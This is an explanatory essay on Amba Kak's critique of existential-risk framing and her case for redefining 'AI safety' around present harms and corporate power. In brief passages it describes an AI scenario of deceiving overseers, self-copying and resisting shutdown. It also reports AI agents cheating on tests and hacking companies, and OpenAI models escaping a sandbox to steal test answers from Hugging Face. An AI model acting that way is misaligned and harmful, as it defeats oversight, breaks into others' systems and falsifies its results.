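# Amba Kak's critique of existential-risk framing and her case for redefining "AI safety"

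## Who is Amba Kak, and what dispute over "AI safety" did she enter?

Amba Kak is a lawyer and technology policy researcher who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a US organisation that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence and the industry behind it. "AI safety" usually means efforts to prevent AI from causing harm. Since 2023, Kak has argued with much of the field over which harms the term should cover. Many researchers, and several heads of the companies building the most capable systems, believe the gravest danger is a future AI that kills or permanently overpowers humanity. Kak focuses on the systems already in use and the few companies that control them.

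### Kak and the AI Now Institute

Kak studied law in India and then, as a Rhodes Scholar, at Oxford, where she also took a degree in the social science of the internet. According to her AI Now Institute profile, *Amba Kak*, she has been a legal adviser to India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike) and a global policy adviser at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

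In November 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, hired Kak as a senior adviser on AI. The FTC hired two of her AI Now colleagues, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month at the agency, in late 2022. Kak and Myers West now run AI Now together.

Kak and Myers West (2023) responded to the excitement over ChatGPT with *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, a report subtitled "Confronting Tech Power" and published on 11 April 2023. The report argued that the core problem with AI is the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry. TIME, which put Kak on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI, called the report "seminal". Kak told the magazine that technology policy is "about understanding power", and that the inner workings of neural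 networks are beside the point. By then she was advising members of Congress, the White House, the European Commission and the British government, and in July 2024 she testified to the Senate on AI and privacy. She later served on the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* described a centre for studying AI's spread into fields such as healthcare and law. The institute has been independent since mid-2022. It is funded by foundations and takes no money from corporate donors. Its staff look for opportunities to change laws and regulations, and work with allied groups to do so. As of late 2026, they cover healthcare, data centres, European policy and national security, and Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist.

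The AI Now Institute studies companies as well as models because only a few companies control what large models need. Its 2023 report traced the big firms' dominance to three advantages. They hold data that others lack because they already track people's behaviour on a vast scale. They also own the chips and data centres for training and running models, so start-ups rent from them, like "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Finally, governments that believe they are in an AI race with China treat these firms as strategic assets, to boost and never restrain. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, a speech to ministers and executives that November, Kak (2023) described how the belief that larger models are always better deepens this dependence, because every developer then needs more of what Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft control.

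Testing one model for errors or bias can therefore reveal a problem without revealing its cause. A hospital might replace a faulty tool, but it gains little bargaining power if every alternative runs on the same few companies' models and servers.

The barnacle image is now dated. By September 2026 Anthropic, a start-up when the report came out, was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A company that size is very unlikely to be waiting for a larger one to buy it. Its rise still fits the report's broader worry, because the group of very powerful firms has gained a member but remains small.

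### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. In a typical scenario, a company builds a system that can act alone for long periods and help design its successors. The system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. It deceives the people overseeing it, copies itself to machines they do not control, and resists shutdown. Each generation of AI improves the next faster than anyone can follow, until nobody can intervene. A catastrophe could also happen without an AI resisting control, if a person used one to design a biological weapon.

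Many of these scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter, quoted in The New Atlantis' *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, describes "autonomous systems" that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of a 2025 AI Now Institute report, points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft instead set a financial test of $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. AI Now objects that such a vague goal is hard to argue against, and that companies can keep telling investors and governments that it is approaching.

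A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Under the definition in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the meeting of that name, a frontier model must match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model can lose the label when more advanced ones appear.

Present harms are damage from AI systems already in use, such as wrongful denial of care, fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. In a November 2023 speech, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave the example of an older man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes her asking whether that was not existential for him. Kak repeated the point the next day. Harris was using "existential" in a different sense from the one above, since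 the man's loss may ruin or end his life but does not threaten the species. Somebody who fears extinction can accept everything she said about him and still rank the dangers differently.

The two kinds of danger also leave different evidence. A patient who loses health coverage has a letter of refusal and can appeal or sue. Nobody would be left to study an extinction, so people who fear it have to reason from how models behave today and where the technology seems to be heading. Much of the mistrust between the camps comes from this difference. Those focused on present harms think speculation is crowding out documented injury, while those worried about extinction think they are being asked for proof that could only arrive too late.

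### From the pause letter to the alarm of 2026

Worries about machines overpowering people are old, but they became a mass political issue in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed it.

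A second text followed on 30 May, seven weeks after "Confronting Tech Power". In a single sentence, its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no policy. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. For critics of the industry, Altman and Hassabis were the most notable signatories, because they ran frontier labs that kept building the kind of technology they had warned might end humanity.

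Governments took up the subject at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the meeting as the first of its kind, aimed at finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Before the summit, the UK government had defined AI safety broadly as preventing harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm, whether to one person or the whole world. But it limited the agenda largely to misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were better left to existing international forums and national policy.

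The organisers had practical reasons for keeping the scope narrow. Other bodies were already discussing bias and discrimination, and the organisers wanted a focused conversation among about 100 people. CSIS also notes that the summit included China, Kenya and other countries that existing forums had left out. But many civil society groups took the narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had captured the idea of safety. Most of the groups gathered in London were not invited and met at the British Library instead, which reinforced that view.

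Kak was one of three civil society representatives at the summit, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. On the second day, leaders of ten governments and the European Union met companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Kak welcomed the promise of tests before release but called the voluntary arrangement fragile. AI Now and eleven other organisations and individuals also signed a joint statement, *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, asking governments to enforce existing law against harms already occurring.

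Delegates at Bletchley thought the AI systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk. Three years later, people inside the labs were far more worried. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of such a system unless alignment became more robust. Senator Bernie Sanders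 proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is for extinction, while the 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for things going "really, really badly", which could include much more than extinction. Each figure is one person's judgement under great uncertainty rather than a measured frequency. The alarm had stronger grounds than in 2023, though some observers took Hubinger's post for marketing ahead of the stock market listing. Over the previous year, frontier models had made large gains in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research, the abilities on which the loss-of-control scenarios depend.

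### The camps, and Kak's place among them

By 2023, "AI safety" had become the name of a faction. The term used to mean practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to that year's AI factions that lists "AI Safety" among them. This faction is the x-risk community, the researchers, organisations and campaigners who treat existential risk from AI as a leading priority. Its members disagree about what to do. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes time is running out to stop a superhuman AI, as Kaste (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR. Hubinger shares the fear but works at a company building ever more capable models.

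Accelerationists want to speed up AI development rather than pause it. The best known is the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to bring something close to utopia and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), wants to build and spread it faster and without limits. Frontier labs do not fit neatly into either camp, because their leaders sign warnings about AI while racing each other to build it.

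Then there are the critics who start from present harms and corporate power. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, drew a similar line between people concerned with far-future risks and people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfake videos do already. None of this follows party lines. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, mentions an AI bill that put the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on the same side. (Justen discloses that a major funder in the dispute, Coefficient Giving, supports his employer.)

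Kak is a critic of corporate power, and her institute, AI Now, rejects the idea that the choice is between speeding AI up and slowing it down. In *The AGI Mythology*, AI Now argued that x-risk talk had narrowed the policy debate to those two options, and that boosters and "fearmongering" both portray AI as supremely capable. Similarly, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru said extinction claims were overblown and attributed them to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Khlaaf told WIRED in November 2026 that extinction claims were unsubstantiated, according to a summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

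Those are the words of Kak's institute and her allies, and her own have often been milder. At Bletchley she did not dismiss risks at the frontier, but said that attention to them must not give the present "a clean chit", an Indian expression for a clean bill of health. That month, in their Atlantic essay *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, Kak and Myers West (2023) complained that discussions of AI were far removed from its actual use. In August 2026 Kak was still pressing for binding rules on the industry, saying in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that the time of looking to technology executives for answers to social and political questions was over.

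Kak makes three claims in her critique of existential-risk framing. She argues that attention to existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, the harms AI is doing now. She also argues that the framing gives frontier labs more say over how governments regulate AI. Finally, she argues that "AI safety" has shrunk to technical tests of models in laboratories, when it should also cover what AI systems do to people when companies and governments use them.

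## Does talk of existential risk divert attention and strengthen AI companies?

Kak made both charges in a 2023 interview with Annie Lowrey of The Atlantic, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. She said the letter frightened people into "complacency and inaction". She also said that everybody was discussing extinction and other futuristic risks, and that this was distracting from what "really scares these companies", namely "Regulation today."

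The diversion claim can mean at least three things: that people worry less about present harms once they hear about extinction, that lawmakers and funders do less about those harms, or that companies talk about extinction deliberately to escape regulation. Each needs different evidence, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

The pause letter fits poorly with the claims that talk of existential risk diverts attention and strengthens AI companies. The letter also called for new regulators and for legal liability when AI causes harm. Altman, whose company had just released GPT-4, did not sign it.

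### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

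Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ mainly in content. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

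The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If fear of existential harm reduces concern about immediate harms, these participants should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
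|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few differences will appear significant by chance, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

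Six of the seven changes are increases. Only one, a rise in concern, is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it comes from a question that Hoes and Gilardi later suspected mixed up likelihood and impact. The one decrease, in the second study, deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. People who had just read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, roughly as the diversion claim predicts. The result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third study.

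Hoes cautiously concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The x-risk blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

That is too strong. Reading five headlines once is very different from following three years of news coverage. A participant rating risks can also give both bias and extinction a nine, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, makes a similar reservation. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'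 attention.

### Laws, grants and lawmakers' time

The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of talk about extinction narrowing an official agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one with threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. But two days before the summit opened, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. At Bletchley, Kak cited the order as a sign of momentum outside the summit, because it encouraged the FTC to consider new rules to protect competition in AI.

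Other indicators from 2023 also show no sign that present harms lost attention or funding. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and for the AI Now Institute rose after that spring's widespread coverage of extinction risk. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. But ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, so present harms might have gained even more attention and funding without the talk of extinction.

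Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cite money and staff as evidence on the other side. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also ran a fellowship that placed a technology specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the x-risk community had influence, but weaker evidence that it diverted attention or money from other AI issues. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, and a senator without that specialist might have given AI less attention.

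The biggest recent threat to laws on present harms was a 2025 attempt by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Kak called this "unconscionable" in AI Now Institute's *The GOP bill that would unleash AI is getting closer to passing*, since harms to children and workers were "no longer theoretical". After the Senate rejected the plan, she said companies knew how much even a five-year delay would have been worth to them, according to AI Now Institute's *Senators came to their senses on AI regulation ban*. That fits her view that regulation today is what companies fear. But the ban's supporters mostly talked about innovation and competition with China rather than existential risk. The AI Now Institute blamed the same two arguments for deregulation in its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*.

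The AI Now Institute sees an indirect link between talk of existential risk and the strengthening of AI companies. If AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, the institute argues, keeping it from China starts to look essential, and helping American companies win becomes national policy. This is plausible, though governments have plenty of other reasons to want to beat China.

By 2026 some legislators were addressing both kinds of risk in the same bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal proposal that combines audits for catastrophic risk with measures on jobs. Kak could fairly object that the bill does less about jobs, since it would require frontier developers to hire a licensed outside auditor, while its labour measures are mainly meant to improve understanding of AI's effects on work. Even the audits look weak, because the draft apparently gives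 nobody the power to make a company follow the auditor's advice.

Some harms no longer fit the division between present harms and existential risk. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) describes AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The hacked companies have already been harmed, and the x-risk community had long predicted that capable systems would behave this way, so a legislator who responds to the hacking is working on both problems.

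On the available evidence, talk of extinction can dominate a particular meeting, but nobody has shown that it has reduced the overall effort to address present harms.

### Do companies mean to distract?

Kak's remark to Lowrey is ambiguous about intent. She said "They're distracting" straight after listing the futuristic risks, so "they" could mean the risks or the people talking about them. Timnit Gebru's charge of regulatory capture is more direct. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her calling the companies' warnings "a ploy", which is a claim about motive that Kak does not clearly make in her remark.

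The blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes every version of the claim that commercial motives drive warnings about existential risk. It first points to people with no commercial reason to give such warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

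Alexander also shows that Dario Amodei was worried about the risks of AI long before he co-founded his company. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that AI organisations would have to cooperate to avoid an arms race. These statements are hard to explain as marketing for a firm founded in 2021.

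This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere and that the fear did not originate in corporate publicity departments. It is weaker evidence about companies as a whole, because a firm's lobbyists can exploit a fear that its chief executive honestly holds. In Alexander's own account of OpenAI, Amodei's safety faction usually lost to a more commercial one.

Lobbying is a better guide to what companies want, and the most useful case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill through its political arm.

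OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. After legislators made many of them, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The episode supports half of what Kak told Lowrey, that companies feared regulation. Altman's company fought a binding law on catastrophic risk about fifteen months after he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the regulation companies feared had grown out of concern about existential risk, so talking about that risk is a poor way to avoid regulation. Companies do not usually lobby against rules that cost them nothing, so the episode also counts against Müller and Spielkamp's suggestion that long-term risks are convenient for companies because they threaten no current business model.

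### How alarm could become authority

Kak has never had to set out the authority claim, that x-risk talk gives frontier labs more say over the rules, as a formal argument. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Frontier labs present AI as something so powerful and strange that only they understand it. Kak said this to Lowrey.
2. A few companies control what ever larger models need. Kak said this at Bletchley.
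3. Governments that are frightened of AI therefore turn to those companies for guidance. Kak has hinted at this, but the reader must supply the causal link.
4. The resulting rules protect the companies' position. This too is largely an inference from her other statements.

In her Bletchley speech, Kak blamed concentration on a business model built on surveillance and on regulators who had acted too late. She did not blame it on extinction fears, although readers often connect these points through the speech. She warned that concentration could give a handful of companies outsized influence over democratic institutions and make the financial system depend on a few suppliers whose failure would bring down many others.

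Kak then said she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices in a conversation that people representing the public should be leading. She hoped the later summits in Korea and France would be designed to contest concentrated power. The guest list is evidence of who had access, though a summit on any expensive technology might well have invited its manufacturers.

The AGI chapter of *Artificial Power* makes the missing step in the argument more explicit. The AI Now Institute wrote that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres because he thought AI had the best chance of solving climate change. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has little reason to consult people outside the industry.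 Nurses lose their say over AI in patient care, and parents lose theirs over facial recognition in schools, because technical skill now counts as expertise in everything.

The institute's complaint that x-risk talk also exaggerates what AI can do, and so attracts customers and investors, has become much less convincing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The incident shows that dangerous abilities are now real and not just a marketing claim. The institute's question about who gets to decide is still relevant, and arguably matters more when the systems are powerful.

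Kak returned to that question in August 2026, after Meta had agreed to pay states up to $17.1 billion over products that harmed children. She told Democracy Now! that fines and lawsuits after the damage was done were not enough, and that rules had to address "the root cause of the business model". When she said the era of looking to technology executives for answers was over, she was talking about technology policy in general. Applying her remark to the executives who were then warning about extinction is a reasonable inference.

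Alexander's evidence bears on this argument, though he may not have intended it to. If independent scientists share the labs' fears, a frightened government can ask Yoshua Bengio for advice and does not need Sam Altman. Alarm can also increase the state's power over companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that earlier in 2026 export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. The labs had little control over these decisions, and neither did the public, since officials acted with few rules and little transparency.

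### "Pacing the Frontier" and the antitrust waiver

Nolan's article covered "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

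Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why the labs wanted the government involved. Suppose two labs would both prefer to go slowly. If only one slows down, it loses customers and investors. Each is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, so both go faster than they would like. An outside authority that can monitor both labs and enforce the same limit on them would solve the problem.

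The industry seems to be asking for regulation here, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the authority claim were true. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The companies were proposing which danger the government should address and what kind of tool it should use, and a nurse or a union might disagree with them on both.

By September the labs were discussing a slowdown among themselves. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so companies could coordinate. They needed a waiver because competitors who agree, for any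 reason, to produce less or release products later are doing what a cartel does.

Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, for allegedly making such an agreement. Stan noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that their complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination would require a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

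The waiver also met resistance in Washington. Companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

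Unlike the charge of a ruse, the authority claim does not require insincerity. Doctors who support medical licensing may honestly believe that unqualified practitioners kill patients, and they may be right, but licensing still raises doctors' incomes and gives them a large say over who may practise. Showing that they worried about quacks as students would prove their good faith without changing either effect. Similarly, even if Alexander completely refutes the idea of a corporate plot, a slowdown designed with the labs' help might still strengthen them.

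Whether a slowdown would strengthen the leading AI companies depends on its design. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models would let smaller rivals catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to want one. An expensive licence, or a private forum where the leaders agreed on the pace of development, would help them far more. A slowdown could also sharply reduce the leaders' valuations, which investors have based on the expectation of rapid progress.

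The scope of the exemption is therefore more revealing than anyone's motives. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller finds that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, through several existing routes with varying degrees of oversight. If he is right, the companies need to explain what a broad exemption would let them do that those routes would not.

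## What does Kak want "AI safety" to mean?

Kak gave her definition at Bletchley, in written comments on the AI companies' promise of pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. She welcomed the tests but objected to stopping there.

Kak wrote that the fundamental question was how to define safety, and "crucially, safety for whom?" She wrote that laboratory science could not settle this alone. Evaluators also had to study AI systems where people use them, and developers had to design the systems to protect the people they affect. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas is safer for the general public, but the refusal doesn't protect a patient whose insurer uses the same model to reject claims. The joint statement by the AI Now Institute and its allies contains almost the same wording, so the coalition shares Kak's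 definition.

Kak called the promise fragile because a developer has little reason to make product changes that hurt its profits, and she wanted legislators to write it into law. Later events partly support her. In September 2026 Anthropic, which had taken part in the Bletchley session, declined to submit its latest model to the British government's testing institute, Ruberry reported for Semafor in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Days earlier, as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science committee, had asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment, according to the minister Chris Elmore in Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), a written parliamentary question and answer,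 but each company chooses whether to take part.

### The burden of proof

Kak wrote that AI systems must not be released widely unless they "demonstrate they have sufficiently addressed risks", including by complying with existing law. A company would have to show that its system is safe enough before selling it, and regulators would not first have to prove harm. Her comments and a study that AI Now published the following year together imply a procedure, though the order of the steps is an inference.

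1. The developer documents its training data, what the system is for, what could go wrong and what it has done about it.
2. Independent evaluators test the system. They have enough money and access to do the job, and legal protection if the company dislikes the results.
3. A failed test has enforceable consequences, such as a fine or a refusal to allow the product on the market.
4. Systems already on the market face the same scrutiny. Kak asked what would happen to products with known effects on jobs, privacy and the quality of information.

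The Bletchley commitments covered part of the second step and little else.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), an AI Now Institute study with an introduction by Kak and Myers West, looked for a working example of such a rule in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company cannot market a new medicine to doctors until the FDA has examined the evidence and approved it. The institute concluded that this requirement gives the agency most of its power. A rich technology firm can budget for fines, but a drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval. The FDA has a much worse record of dealing with problems once a drug is on the market.

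Requiring approval before release also produces knowledge. Kak and Myers West cited the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also evaluates both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. Policymakers mostly don't ask whether AI works, and without knowing that, they cannot say whether a given risk is worth taking.

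AI Now found that the FDA's model for regulating drugs fits AI best when applied to applications, meaning finished products with a definite purpose. Base models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, are harder to regulate this way because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with them. For base models, AI Now suggested looking at financial regulation instead. It did not call for an "FDA for AI" and took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

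Kak had already used the language of bank regulation at Bletchley, when she cited warnings from the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England about single points of failure. Bank supervisors make banks hold capital against losses, test how they would cope in a crisis and watch most closely the ones whose collapse would spread, but they don't approve every loan. By analogy, a supervisor of base models would track how many hospitals, insurers and banks depend on each model, and check what they would do if it failed. The analogy is weaker for the worst dangers, because nothing comparable to a capital buffer could absorb the harm from a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help.

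Admirers of the FDA disagree about where approval should be required. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the agency's methods to base models themselves.

A more awkward problem for Kak is that making companies prove safety could worsen the concentration of power she objects to, because large companies can afford the expense more easily than small ones. AI Now acknowledged that the FDA's hurdles hold back competition among drug makers, that company fees pay for its reviews, and that staff move back and forth between the agency and the industry. Kak and Myers West themselves wondered whether the kind of licensing scheme Microsoft had lobbied for would favour dominant firms. Regulating applications reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since small companies make applications too.

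### A tool that decides healthcare coverage

At Bletchley, Kak borrowed Harris's example of an older person denied healthcare coverage. Suppose an insurer wants to buy a tool that reads medical records and recommends whether to pay for rehabilitation after surgery.

In a laboratory test, the developer runs the tool on 10,000 past requests and compares its recommendations with the insurer's final decisions. The developer can also change one detail in a file, such as the patient's postcode, and see whether the recommendation changes. These tests are cheap, repeatable and harmless. They would detect a tool that misreads records or treats identical patients differently.

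They could also miss the most important fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurer wrongly refused 1,000 of those 10,000 requests, but only 50 of the patients appealed, all successfully. The records would show 50 wrongful refusals, or 0.5% of requests, when the true figure is 10%. A tool that reproduced the insurer's final decisions exactly would get a perfect score while wrongly refusing almost one patient in ten, and more testing on the same records would not reveal this.

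Independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, to find the fault. An evaluator who visited the insurer would also learn things that are not in the model. Staff may have a minute per case and a manager who dislikes seeing the tool overruled, and the refusal letter may not explain how to appeal. Because of such conditions, the same software could do much more harm at one insurer than at another.

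AI Now's study distinguishes the "users" of a system, who buy it, from its "subjects", the people they use it on. Here the insurer is the user and the patient is the subject. An insurer that saves money on wrongful refusals may be satisfied with the tool, so ordinary customer feedback will not correct it.

Evidence from use is hard to get before use is allowed. Drug regulators handle this problem with trials. The insurer could first run the tool alongside its human reviewers without acting on its output, then try it on a few hundred patients with a doctor signing off on every refusal. Kak's condition allows for such trials because it applies to systems "released widely".

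### Safe enough by whose standard?

If the doctors find that the tool wrongly refuses 3% of patients, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Safety engineers try to settle this before testing begins by setting a risk threshold, the level of risk a society or person is willing to bear. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

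Kak's colleagues argue that the AI industry has skipped this step. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse frontier labs and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vague alternatives. They say technologists have promoted their own thresholds where none were agreed, skewed by a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks, and so make life-and-death decisions that belong to democratic institutions. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly worried about military uses of AI, where they expect lower standards to damage American security. This is their argument rather than Kak's, but it answers her question about whom safety is for in a similar way.

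Their argument about thresholds is strong. When a lab reports that its model passed an evaluation, the public learns little unless the lab also explains how often the model is allowed to fail and who agreed to that. Their claim that existential fears help to lower standards is less convincing, because someone who thinks a system might kill everybody would normally want a stricter threshold. The fear loosens standards only when combined with the belief that a rival will build the system anyway, and many in the x-risk community reject that belief and want everyone to stop.

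### How independent are the evaluators?

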